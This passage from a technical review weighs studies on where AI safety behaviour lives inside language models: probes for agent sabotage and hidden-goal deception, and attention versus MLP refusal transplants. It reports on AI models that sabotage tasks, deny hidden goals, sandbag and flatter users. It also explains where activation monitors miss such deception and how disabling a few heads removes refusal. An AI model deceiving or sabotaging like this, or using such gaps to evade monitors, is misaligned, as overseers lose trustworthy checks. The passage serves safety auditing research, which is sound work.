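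The best probes were about as accurate as prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro to classify the same requests, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. A combined system that passed the least certain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than either method alone, though the error bars were wide. The work informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on Gemini. Jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations remained difficult. Solving the problem of long inputs required a new way of combining tokens, but no change to the layer or component the probes read.

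### Probes for sabotage and deception

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes could detect sabotage by AI agents. They built a training set of 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model's last reply contradicts something established earlier. Their probes read six layers, spaced from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. The two simpler designs use only the last token, while the two larger ones combine information across layers and across all tokens of the final exchange.

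The main test used SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated tasks in which some agents receive a harmless assignment and a secret one. After each action, the researchers inserted a question asking whether the agent had done anything the user had not requested. They filled in the answer "Yes" and then "No", and used the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers.

The best probes reached an AUC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read the agent's actions as text. On BashArena, a second set of tasks, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. These differences are small, but they were larger at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where a probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a text monitor based on Kimi K3.

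In at least one model, probes did better when they read more of the residual stream. When Kimi K3 was the agent, the ensemble of linear probes at the last token reached 0.89, while the designs that span layers and tokens reached 0.98. On the other large models, the four designs were within 0.05 of each other.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested eight models fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. These lies can't be detected from the text alone, because the same denial is true of one model and false of another. AUCs ranged from 0.904 to 0.997 on five of the eight models, but the AUC was only 0.63 on one trained to underperform in maths. It rose to 0.93 for that model once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour.

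Probes had no overall advantage over a simpler method here. The simpler method, which compared the probabilities that a model assigned to admitting and denying a lie, had a median AUC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the researchers' largest probe.

One of the eight models promoted a particular cloud provider, but only when its instructions described the user as a business customer. A probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers, with a false alarm rate of 2%. When the instructions described a free user, the probe caught 2% of the false denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal with free users. If so, probes on attention or MLP updates would probably fail on the same conversations, and the auditor would need to test different prompts.

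### How little of the stream an audit reads

The argument that the residual stream is enough assumes a complete recording of it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the stream takes 65 successive values at each token, each a vector of 4,096 numbers, so a 1,000-token conversation produces 65,000 vectors. A probe at one layer reads about 1.5% of these vectors if it covers every token, and a single vector if it covers one token.

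Recent monitors are still this selective. The monitor in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reads only the input to one block. It compresses each token's 5,120 numbers to 64 and passes them to a small recurrent network that carries information forward through the conversation.

| Work | Depth | Token positions |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues, removing a direction | Every layer and half-step | All |
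| Kramár and colleagues | One middle layer | All tokens of the input |
| *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* | Input to one block | All, in sequence |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, simpler probes | Six layers | The last token |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, larger probes | Six layers | The final exchange |

An auditor who reads the residual stream only once every ten layers can no longer recover the individual updates by subtraction. The difference between two consecutive readings is the sum of 20 updates, ten from attention and ten from MLPs, and the auditor can't tell from that sum what each type contributed.

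### When updates cancel

Updates can cancel between the places where an auditor takes readings. Suppose a probe measures the stream along a direction w, and that on harmful prompts attention adds 2 along this direction and the MLP then subtracts 2:

| Reading along w | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before the layer, x | 0 | 0 |
| Attention update, a | +2 | 0 |
| Between the sublayers, x_mid | 2 | 0 |
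| MLP update, m | −2 | 0 |
| After the layer, x_next | 0 | 0 |

A probe between the sublayers separates the prompts perfectly, and so does a probe on either sublayer's update. A probe after the layer can't separate them along w, even though attention detected the harm and the MLP responded to it.

Whether the auditor can still find the signal in x_next depends on what else the MLP wrote. If the MLP removed the signal along w but wrote "refuse" along another direction, a new probe trained on x_next could find it. If the MLP exactly reversed attention's update, so that m = −a, nothing remains for a probe to find at that position. Later components can't use the signal there either, because only the MLP in the same layer reads x_mid.

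Cancellation over several layers is more troublesome. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) studied how later components erase the output of earlier ones in a small language model. The study tracked how much of a component's output b was still in the stream x with the ratio

PR = (x · b) / (b · b)

The ratio is about 1 while the output is intact and about 0 after erasure. In a large model, an attention head might write a signal of harm in layer 10, components in layers 11 to 14 might act on it, and another component might then erase it in layer 15. A probe at layer 20 would miss the signal even though it had influenced the answer.

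Cancellation within a layer seems to be mild for harmfulness in ordinary prompts. Weng and colleagues measured near-zero separability gains for MLPs, so an auditor who read only the ends of layers would have lost little on their prompts. Refusal shows more cancellation because attention often opposes what the MLPs write, and a single reading late in the network would show only the net result.

### Which component wrote the signal

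An auditor who finds a strong signal in the residual stream still doesn't know which weights to inspect. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) examined a direction that separates questions about real entities from questions about invented ones. MLPs contributed 42.3 of the total gap of 49.8 between the two kinds of question along this direction, and attention contributed 7.5, but a probe on the final stream would measure only the total.

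The breakdown also doesn't predict what happens when a component is removed. The model originally declined 60% of questions about invented entities and answered every question about real ones correctly. When the researchers switched off attention from layer 17 onwards, the first figure rose to 75% and the second fell to 95%. Late attention had been suppressing correct refusals, although it opposed the detection signal only mildly, in two layers. Readings at every half-step would show what each component wrote, but the auditor would still need an intervention to discover this effect.

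### Information at other positions

A model can keep information at one token position and read it later through attention, so a probe at the wrong position can fail even if it reads the right layer. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B scenarios with an incentive to mislead but no instruction to do so. Probes on the response tokens distinguished deceptive from honest answers with 93.4% balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%. At the last prompt token, balanced accuracy was only 53.0%.

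The best steering direction still came from the last token of the prompt. In scenarios that tempted the model to leave out important facts, its average deception score was 49.7 out of 100. Subtracting a direction derived from that token lowered the score to 14.0, and adding it raised the score to 87.8. An auditor who trusted the failed probe would have missed a direction with a large effect on deception.

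An auditor who reads the residual stream only at the position just before the answer can also miss information that attention hasn't moved there from earlier positions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) estimates that the stream effectively uses between 8 and 15 dimensions at that position in four open models. Positions within the text used more than 33 in the three models with a reported comparison. Moral content was readable within the text but not at the last position before the answer, so any influence it has on refusal must pass through the attention heads that write to that last position.

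### Whether a simple probe can read the signal

A model's activations can seem to contain a lot of information or almost none, depending on the probe. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers that DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, would give to multiple-choice questions. A linear probe was right 31.85% of the time. An attention probe, which learns which tokens to weigh most heavily, was right 87.98% of the time on activations from the same model. It also passed the random-label check, because it did no better than chance when trained on random labels.

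*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) reports a similar comparison for hallucinations, in which attention probes scored up to 23.1 AUC points higher. The best layer varied with the model and the task. Attention patterns are even harder for a linear probe to read. Each attention weight depends on a product of vectors from two positions, so no weighted sum of the residual stream at one position can reproduce it. Many circuit-tracing tools also leave these patterns unexplained.

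Deception poses a further problem because it takes different forms. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-9B with pairs of instructions to be honest or dishonest, and tested them on ten deception datasets. A standard pair gave a mean AUC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Choosing the best-matched probe for each dataset gave 0.797, which is an upper bound because the researchers chose those probes after seeing the test results.

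The information was present. Probes trained on examples from the same dataset as the test reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. In a separate analysis of 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice among three layers explained 2.7%.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, reached a similar result in Llama-3.1-8B. Their probe, trained on role-played deception, scored an AUC of only 0.606 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. When they restricted the same training data to about 14 dimensions of the stream, the AUC rose to 0.832. They needed examples of sandbagging to choose those dimensions, so an auditor who doesn't know what kind of deception to expect couldn't simply repeat the method.

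These failures support the view that the residual stream holds the relevant information, but they also show that an ordinary probe may learn the wrong part of it. Training probes on more varied data may help more than reading other components. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes kept improving up to about 153,000 training examples, whereas Natarajan and colleagues trained each probe on about 200 facts. Neither group tested whether probes on attention or MLP updates would generalise better from the same examples.

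### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

A model may use only part of the information a probe finds. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, by copying larger and larger portions of its moral representation from one request to its partner, using 42 matched pairs. The model's moral judgements changed more as the copied portion grew, but the effect on refusal levelled off after a single direction representing harm. About three quarters of what drives refusal was outside the moral representation. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, refusal did respond to broader moral content.

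In OLMo-3, removing the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate from 25% to zero but left the moral representation and the model's moral judgements almost unchanged. An auditor could easily mistake that representation for the basis of refusal, because probes read it with 100% accuracy. Probes for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, can likewise detect it accurately but be poor at steering the model's behavior.

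The point in the text at which a probe reads the residual stream also affects whether the result is evidence about the moment of deception. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, asked Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B to judge whether responses they had written earlier were deceptive. A linear probe on the residual stream just before the verdict separated deceptive from honest responses with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.96.

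They then looked for the same direction while the models were writing the responses. Probes trained without access to the model's reasoning had an AUC of 0.66 to 0.69. This is above the 0.5 expected by chance, but 5% of random directions scored above 0.73 in Qwen and above 0.82 in GPT-OSS. The recognition direction was therefore no more active during deception than a random direction might be.

This result shows that a direction for recognising deception afterwards doesn't necessarily detect deception in progress. It doesn't show that the models failed to recognise their deception as they wrote. Asad and colleagues averaged the activations over whole responses, and a few strong components, including one that tracked response length, dominated the averages, so a brief signal could have disappeared.

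Hollinsworth and colleagues succeeded when they inserted a question about honesty after each action and read the residual stream at the answer. The question can lead attention to collect relevant information from earlier positions. Their results therefore support asking the model about its conduct and then reading the stream, but they are weaker evidence that a probe would find the same signal during the action itself.

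### How to settle the dispute

No one disputes that a complete recording of the residual stream contains the updates, but people disagree about how much of the stream an auditor must sample, whether a probe of practical size can read the relevant signal, and whether the model uses that signal.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), the closest existing test of readability, compared probes on different activations in three models, using harmful requests about chemistry. Probes on attention and MLP activations outperformed residual-stream probes by 7% to 12% on a log-scaled version of AUC, and the residual stream was often the worst option. The algebra above shows that a residual-stream probe could close this gap by reading the states before and after each update, but it would have twice as many inputs and might need more training data.

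To settle the question, researchers would record x, a, x_mid, m and x_next at every layer and position on the same prompts. They would train probes on each of these separately and on the stream states combined, using the same examples and number of parameters for every probe. They would then compare how much harm each probe misses at a fixed rate of false alarms, both on kinds of request absent from training and on models whose refusal has weakened. Finally, they would remove or patch the signals the best probes found to check whether the model uses them.

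If a probe on x_next alone did as well as probes on the combined stream states or the updates, auditors could keep their single-layer monitors. If only the probe on the combined states matched the probes on the updates, the residual stream would be enough, but auditors would have to read it between sublayers as well as between layers. If probes on the updates still did better, auditors would have a practical reason to examine attention and MLPs separately, even though the stream contains the same information.

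## The view that safety behaviour is concentrated in one component type

An audit would be much simpler if safety behaviour depended almost entirely on one component type. Several research groups have found evidence of such concentration, but they disagree about whether it is in the MLPs or in a small number of attention heads.

### Transplanting refusal between models

The most direct case that safety behaviour is concentrated in MLPs comes from weight transplants by Zong and colleagues. In each of their two model pairs, only one model had been through the safety training under study. The Qwen pair is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 28-layer reasoning model, and RealSafe-R1-7B, which received safety training on about 15,000 harmful queries and jailbreak prompts. The Llama pair is Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and saferlhf_ultra_sft, a version of it fine-tuned on a safety dataset.

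The researchers took harmful prompts from three benchmarks and kept 30 from each that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered. They then transplanted either all the attention weights or all the MLP weights into the partner and counted refusals by hand. Because of this selection, the partner refuses roughly 0 of the 30 prompts from each benchmark before any transplant, and the safety-trained model refuses roughly all of them.

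| Pair | Benchmark | Refusals with MLP weights moved, of 30 | Refusals with attention weights moved, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | TwinPrompt | 19 | 5 |
| Qwen | SGXSTest | 17 | 2 |
| Qwen | AdvBench | 27 | 10 |
| Llama | TwinPrompt | 21 | 5 |
| Llama | SGXSTest | 4 | 0 |
| Llama | AdvBench | 17 | 0 |

The MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights in every comparison. When Zong and colleagues repeated the test on the Qwen pair with 100 new prompts, the MLP hybrid refused 61 and the attention hybrid refused 8.

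In the Qwen pair, the MLP weights that restore most of the wanted refusals also cause most of the unwanted ones. On 100 harmless prompts selected in a similar way, the MLP hybrid wrongly refused 33 and the attention hybrid 2.

### Are layers 8 to 11 special?

Zong and colleagues next asked which MLPs mattered most. They divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and transplanted each block alone. They then combined blocks, adding at each step the one that increased refusals most. The block of layers 8 to 11 was added first in all six searches, one for each combination of pair and benchmark.

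This result is weaker than it sounds, because the block never led the next-best block by more than one refusal out of 30. In both SGXSTest searches it tied with other blocks on refusals, and the tiebreaker was the number of safe answers that weren't refusals. On the 100 new prompts, it restored 13 refusals and the next-best block restored 11. The same block coming first in two architectures is some evidence that these layers matter, but it doesn't justify an audit that examines only them.

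In the Llama pair, transplanting any single block restores few refusals. On AdvBench, the eight blocks restored a total of one refusal when transplanted separately and 17 when transplanted together. On TwinPrompt, they restored 3 separately and 21 together. An auditor who tested these blocks one at a time would see almost no effect, although together they can restore more than half of the missing refusals.

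Adding a block sometimes reduced the number of restored refusals. Going from six blocks to seven lowered it from 24 to 19 in the Qwen pair on TwinPrompt and from 8 to 4 in the Llama pair on SGXSTest. Zong and colleagues conclude that the blocks interact and that a well-chosen subset can work better than the full set.

Some of these drops may be chance, because the models generated text partly at random. The researchers also tested the Qwen hybrids on 30 harmless prompts from another benchmark, adding the seven blocks in three different orders. The final hybrid has the same weights whatever the order, yet it wrongly refused 3, 3 and 6 prompts in the three runs. When the seventh block was added, refusals on the 100 new prompts fell from 64 to 61, which is well within that kind of variation. The rise from 1 to 17 on AdvBench is much too large to explain this way, so the evidence that blocks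 depend on each other is stronger than the evidence that they interfere with each other.

### MLPs hold most of the weights

The MLP transplant also moves far more of the model. In each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the query and output matrices are each 4,096 by 4,096, and the key and value matrices are smaller because heads share them. The MLP has three matrices, each 4,096 by 14,336:

attention: 2 × (4,096 × 4,096) + 2 × (4,096 × 1,024) ≈ 42 million weights

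MLP: 3 × (4,096 × 14,336) ≈ 176 million weights

In the Llama pair, the MLP transplant moves 4.2 times as many weights as the attention transplant. The Qwen pair has about 29 million attention weights and 204 million MLP weights per layer, a ratio of almost seven. Zong and colleagues did not control for this difference.

If safety training had spread its effect evenly over all these weights, MLPs would account for about 81% of the effect in the Llama pair and 87% in the Qwen pair. In the table above, they account in total for 42 of 47 refusals (89%) in the Llama pair and 63 of 80 (79%) in the Qwen pair. These shares are close to what the number of weights alone would predict, though this is only a rough check because refusals don't have to rise in proportion to the number of weights moved.

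The block experiments allow a better comparison. In the Qwen pair, a block of four MLPs has almost exactly as many weights as all 28 attention sublayers combined:

| Weights moved in the Qwen pair | Number of weights | TwinPrompt, of 30 | SGXSTest, of 30 | AdvBench, of 30 | New prompts, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention | 0.82 billion | 5 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| MLPs in layers 8–11 | 0.81 billion | 7 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
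| Average block of four MLPs | 0.81 billion | 3.6 | 2.4 | 6.7 | about 8 |
| All MLPs | 5.70 billion | 19 | 17 | 27 | 61 |

At equal size, attention does about as well as an average block of MLPs and slightly worse than the best one. The result is similar for the Llama pair, where all the attention weights together are slightly smaller than two MLP blocks. The best pairs of blocks that the searches found restored 4, 1 and 2 refusals on the three benchmarks, and attention restored 5, 0 and 0.

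This comparison also has weaknesses. The attention weights come from every layer, but each block comes from only four neighbouring layers, and blocks seem to work poorly alone. The low counts may be partly noise. On the 100 new prompts, the attention hybrid refused 8, as did each of three hybrids given five complete layers from the start, middle or end of the network. The untouched model might refuse a few of these prompts if run again, but the researchers didn't report testing this. The number of weights moved is an imperfect measure too, because safety training may have barely changed many of them. A stronger control would match the transplants by how much training had changed the weights.

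If most of the change is in the MLPs, it is reasonable for an auditor to search them first, whether the change is there because MLPs specialise in refusal or because they are large. This doesn't justify leaving attention out, because attention may carry as much of the change per parameter.

### Refusals that neither transplant restores

The SGXSTest result for the Llama pair shows another limit. Transplanting the MLP weights restored refusal on 4 of 30 prompts, and transplanting the attention weights restored it on none. Even if all 4 were real effects, restoring refusal on the other 26 would require something that neither transplant supplied.

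The same reasoning applies to the other benchmarks. Together, the two transplants can restore at most the sum of their separate counts, which happens only if they restore refusals on completely different prompts. That leaves at least 60 of the 180 refusals across all six comparisons, and at least 31 on the 100 new prompts, that neither transplant restored.

Some of these refusals may depend on attention and MLP weights changing together. Zong and colleagues transplanted both in half of the network, but never in all of it. In the Llama pair on TwinPrompt, attention and MLP weights from layers 0 to 15 restored 18 refusals, while MLP weights alone restored only 11, even from layers 0 to 19. This suggests that the attention weights contributed something once the matching MLPs were in place. However, this is a single comparison with 30 prompts, and transplanting both from layers 0 to 15 restored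 only 2 refusals on SGXSTest.

The missing refusals could also depend on weights that the component transplants never copied, such as the embedding and unembedding matrices and the normalisation weights. Copying all the attention and MLP weights together, but no others, would distinguish the two explanations. If that hybrid refused nearly everything, the missing refusals would depend on attention and MLPs jointly. If it still answered many of the prompts, the remaining weights would matter too.

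### Safety neurons and safety heads

Earlier studies appeared to support both targets, partly because of where the researchers searched.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) first made the case for individual MLP neurons in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*. They trained versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma first to follow instructions and then to be safe. They ran the models from before and after safety training on the same text, and ranked MLP neurons by how much their activations differed. Then, while the less safe model wrote an answer, they replaced the activations of its top 20,000 neurons, between 3% and 6% of the total, with those of the safer model.

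This recovered more than 90% of the safer model's performance on a safety score. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer had no effect. The result is good evidence that a small share of MLP neurons can account for the difference in safety between the two models.

The result from Chen and colleagues provides little evidence about attention. They defined neurons as parts of MLPs and trained only the MLPs, so the two models had identical attention weights. The activations they copied from the safer model also contain whatever that model had computed up to that point, including information that attention had moved from other tokens.

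Chen and colleagues projected the output vectors of the top safety neurons onto the vocabulary and found no safety-related words among the highest-scoring tokens. An auditor who searched for neurons that promote words like "Sorry" would have missed them.

*On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) makes the corresponding case for attention. It found that disabling a very small number of heads in Llama-2-7b-chat made the model answer many more harmful requests, with little effect on its general abilities. Most heads had almost no effect on safety when disabled individually. The important heads mattered mainly because of where they attend, which suggests that they collect information about harm from the request. But Zhou and colleagues searched only attention, so their result can't show that MLPs matter less.

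Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, searched both attention and the MLPs. They counted any row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in attention, and looked for neurons that were important on every harmful query in a set. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 77% of the safety neurons they found were in attention, although attention has less than half as many weights as the MLPs. This is nearly the opposite of Zong and colleagues' result.

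The 77% figure depends on comparing importance fairly across component types. For an MLP neuron, the researchers measured how much the MLP's output would change without it. For an attention neuron, they approximated the effect using the change in the attention pattern. These changes are on different scales because an attention pattern is a list of weights that sum to one, while an MLP's output is a vector without that constraint. A cutoff that is strict for one may therefore be lenient for the other.

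Zhao, Zhang and colleagues trained only the safety neurons, using 50 examples of refusals. Averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak, the share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered fell from 65.5% to 2.0%. In the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, it fell from 98.8% to 5.3%. Developers can therefore train a model to refuse by changing a small set of weights. At least in the chat version of Llama-2-7B, most of these weights are in attention. The set also includes MLP weights, so the experiment doesn't show that training the attention weights alone would be enough.

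When researchers look for both kinds of component in a single study, they find both. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied why models answer more harmful requests when they reason step by step. In Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched off, they found attention heads that read from the empty space where the reasoning would have been. Removing these heads weakened the model's refusal signal more than removing random heads did.

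Using a different method, Yan and colleagues also found MLP neurons whose removal raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of 13 percentage points, while removing random neurons lowered it by 2. Removing the neurons they found also reduced maths accuracy by 18 points, compared with 7 for the random ones, so these neurons weren't devoted to safety. An auditor who found them damaged couldn't tell from that alone whether the model had become less safe or less capable.

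### Heads that hold refusal back

Most of these studies looked for components that support refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* describes a late drop in refusal and traces it to a few attention heads, mostly in deeper layers, that push strongly against refusal. To find them, the researchers trained a probe on 256 examples to give a refusal score based on the last layer's state, then applied it to each head's output separately.

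Switching off 3% of the attention heads brought harmful answers below 10%. This supports the idea that some unsafe models already have a working tendency to refuse, which a small part of attention suppresses. The researchers warn that such interventions can harm other abilities, and that later components may compensate for a missing head. They also say they left MLPs largely unexamined, so MLPs might also contribute to the drop.

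*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* covered both models in Zong and colleagues' Qwen pair. Zong and colleagues call DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B unaligned, but in that study it gave harmful answers to only 31.2% of the prompts in one standard benchmark, so it had some ability to refuse before the transplant. The MLP weights from RealSafe may have built a new refusal mechanism or strengthened an existing one enough to overcome the heads that opposed it, and the refusal counts are consistent with both.

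Fine-tuning results fit the second possibility. The researchers picked the 700 training examples, out of about 40,000, in which the refusal score dropped most. Training on them cut the model's harmful answers on that benchmark from 31.2% to 3.0%. A model that had to learn from scratch to recognise and refuse harmful requests would probably have needed more examples.

### Three different quantities

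These findings do not conflict, because the methods behind them measure different things. A transplant measures *stored change*, the difference that training made to a set of weights. Disabling a component measures the *effect of removal*. A score like the one Weng and colleagues used for refusal writing measures *visible writing*.

A small example shows how the three can come apart. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse is

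refusal = a × m

where a is how much information about harm attention delivers and m is how strongly the MLPs turn it into refusal. Before safety training, a = 1 and m = 0.1. Training leaves attention alone and raises m to 1.

| Experiment | Calculation | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 × 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Original model with the trained attention weights | 1 × 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Original model with the trained MLP weights | 1 × 1 | 1 |
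| Trained model with attention disabled | 0 × 1 | 0 |

All the stored change is in the MLPs, which also do all the visible writing, but disabling attention removes refusal completely. Researchers would therefore place refusal in the MLPs if they ran only the transplant, and in attention if they only disabled attention.

Zhou and colleagues found almost this pattern in models built on Llama-2-7B. They replaced only the safety-trained model's attention weights with those of the base model, which had no safety training, and the hybrid stayed nearly as safe as before. Disabling a single important head reduced safety much more than replacing all the attention weights. Two models fine-tuned from the same base also shared many of their safety heads. It seems that pretraining produced the heads that collect information about harm, and that safety training relied on them without changing them much.

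Zong and colleagues found that transplanting trained attention weights into a model whose MLPs lack safety training usually adds little refusal. Zhou and colleagues found that a model with trained MLPs loses little when its attention weights are reset to their values from before safety training. Both results suggest that safety training mostly changes weights outside attention, but not that refusal could work without attention. The two studies used different models, and nobody seems to have run both experiments on the same pair of models.

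The example can also explain refusals that neither transplant restores. Suppose training raises both a and m from 0.5 to 1, and the model refuses only when their product is above 0.8. Moving either set of weights alone gives a product of 0.5, which is too low for a refusal, while moving both gives 1. Requests near the boundary between harmful and harmless might behave this way, although Zong and colleagues didn't test this.

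The distinction also helps explain an apparent conflict over depth. Zong and colleagues found the most effective block at layers 8 to 11, about a third of the way through the network, but visible writing in instruct models is strongest near the end. In the Qwen pair, the last block of MLPs restored only 1, 3 and 5 refusals on the three benchmarks. Safety training may change how middle layers represent a request, and late MLPs may then turn that representation into refusal words using weights that training barely altered. Testing this would require transplanting the middle MLPs and measuring whether the late ones write more.

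What an auditor should examine therefore depends on what they want to know. Comparing MLP weights is a reasonable first step for finding out what a round of safety training changed. It is a poor way to certify that later fine-tuning did no harm, because training attention alone can weaken refusal, as Cao and colleagues found with their fine-tuned models. To find out whether refusal depends on a few fragile parts, an auditor has to test the effect of removing parts of both attention and MLPs.

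### Whether the target stays the same

A targeted audit also assumes that the important components stay in the same place, but they may differ between languages. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues compared the safety neurons for English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese and found that the sets typically overlapped by less than 30%. *Who Transfers Safety?* reports that a small set of neurons regulates safety across languages, which would give an auditor a more stable target. Both findings can be true if the shared neurons are a small part of each language's set. An auditor who located the important components with English prompts would still need to check that they matter in the other languages the model is used in.

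Developers may also deliberately change which components carry safety behaviour. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) treats the concentration of safety in a few heads as a weakness, because a model then has little protection if those heads fail. It proposes dropping attention heads during training so that the model learns to spread safety behaviour over many of them. Zong and colleagues propose a similar goal for MLPs. The more developers succeed, the less an auditor can learn from the few components that mattered in an earlier version of the model.

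## Does the division of labour hold for behaviours other than refusal?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from models refusing harmful requests. Auditors also need to know whether a model flatters its users, invents facts or gives malicious advice. If attention usually gathers the information behind a behaviour and MLPs usually turn it into words, the same two checks would work for all of these. But few researchers have compared both component types on behaviours other than refusal, and their results conflict.

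### Sycophancy when a user objects

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studied one form of sycophancy in two small models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. The model answers a factual question, the user replies "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model answers again. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct first answers that the model then replaces with wrong ones.

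The researchers trained linear probes to distinguish conversations in which the model gave way from those in which it didn't. In Gemma-3, the best residual-stream probe was 99.6% accurate and the best MLP probe was 97.3% accurate. They also trained a probe on each attention head, and only a small group of heads, mostly in the middle layers, carried a strong signal. An auditor going by these scores would have no reason to prefer attention.

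Steering gave a different result. Genadi and colleagues pushed activations away from sycophancy along each probe's direction, and along random directions as a control:

| Where they steered | Sycophancy rate, Gemma-3 | Sycophancy rate, Llama-3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Selected attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
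| MLP, random direction | 42.6% | 44.7% |

In Llama-3.2, even steering in a random direction lowered the sycophancy rate by seven to nine percentage points. Steering the attention heads with probes lowered it much more, but steering the MLP or the residual stream with a probe did no better than the random direction. In Gemma-3, steering the MLP made the model slightly more sycophantic.

The differences in Gemma-3 are too small to rely on. Nearly all the published percentages match whole numbers of answers on a test set of 164 questions. If the test set was that size, Gemma-3 abandoned 35 of 86 correct answers without steering, 31 of 90 with head steering and 36 of 82 with MLP steering. The Llama-3.2 result, a fall from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, is much stronger.

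Head steering also worked less well on other questions. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, steering lowered Llama-3.2's rate from 63.9% to 58.8%. Instructing the model to stay truthful lowered it slightly more, to 58.3%.

### Did the heads have an unfair advantage?

Genadi and colleagues searched over both the number of heads and the strength of the push to find the best setting for attention. They steered MLPs mostly one layer at a time. When they did steer several MLP layers in Llama-3.2, they kept the strength fixed:

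| MLP layers steered | Correct first answers | Correct second answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.8% | 37.2% |
| 1 | 51.8% | 41.5% |
| 2 | 49.4% | 38.4% |
| 4 | 41.5% | 36.0% |

Four pushes of the same strength disturb the model much more than one, so the damage may come from the size of the intervention rather than its location. A fairer test would weaken the push at each layer as the number of layers grows.

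The poor result for the residual stream also says less than it seems to. Steering a head adds a constant vector c to the head's output, and the output matrix turns this into a constant change in the stream:

W_O × (output + c) = W_O × output + W_O × c

In Llama-3.2, steering many heads is therefore equivalent to adding one fixed vector to the residual stream at each layer that contains steered heads. Probing the heads was a better way to find useful directions, but adding those vectors directly to the stream would control the behaviour just as well.

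Separate evidence suggests that attention plays a part. As Gemma-3 wrote its second answer, the 32 heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's objection and the model's own apology, while the 32 with the least accurate probes spread their attention more evenly. This fits the idea that attention gathers the information behind the behaviour, although attention patterns alone don't show what a head copies.

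### Training MLP neurons against sycophancy

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, found an advantage for MLPs when they trained weights instead of steering activations. They fine-tuned about 3% of the MLP neurons in two Gemma-2 models and compared this with an existing method that fine-tunes 48 attention heads. Their tests included three sets of questions on which the model chooses between an answer that agrees with the user and one that doesn't. The table gives the share of sycophantic choices:

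| Model and subject | Untrained | Heads trained | MLP neurons trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, language research | 91.3% | 89.8% | 50.0% |
| 2B, philosophy | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.2% |
| 2B, politics | 50.2% | 50.1% | 79.6% |
| 9B, language research | 98.6% | 98.7% | 83.4% |
| 9B, philosophy | 98.7% | 99.3% | 60.8% |
| 9B, politics | 74.2% | 74.0% | 86.1% |

Training the MLP neurons reduced sycophancy on two subjects and increased it on politics. The scores near 50% are hard to interpret because a model that picked answers at random would score about the same. On Syco-Bench, a separate set of tests, the smaller model copied the user's position less after MLP training but accepted more delusional statements.

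Training the heads barely changed any of the scores in the table. This might mean that the heads have little influence on these questions, or only that the training was ineffective. The two methods also used different training data, so the results compare two training setups more than two component types. Still, they show that an auditor can't rule out MLPs as a place to change sycophancy just because one steering method failed there.

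Some MLP neurons affect several behaviours. *H-Neurons* (2025) identified neurons associated with hallucination, meaning confident false answers. Amplifying these neurons also made models more sycophantic, more willing to accept false premises and more likely to follow harmful instructions. The researchers interpret this as a general tendency to comply.

A later re-test, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), confirmed that such neurons predict hallucination and that suppressing them as a group changes accuracy more than suppressing random neurons. It did not confirm that these particular neurons are special. The selection method picked representatives from larger groups of correlated neurons, and no neuron was selected for all three question sets. An auditor could therefore use the selected neurons as a group to influence a model, but couldn't assume that the rest of the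 MLPs lack the same signal.

### How a stated opinion changes the answer

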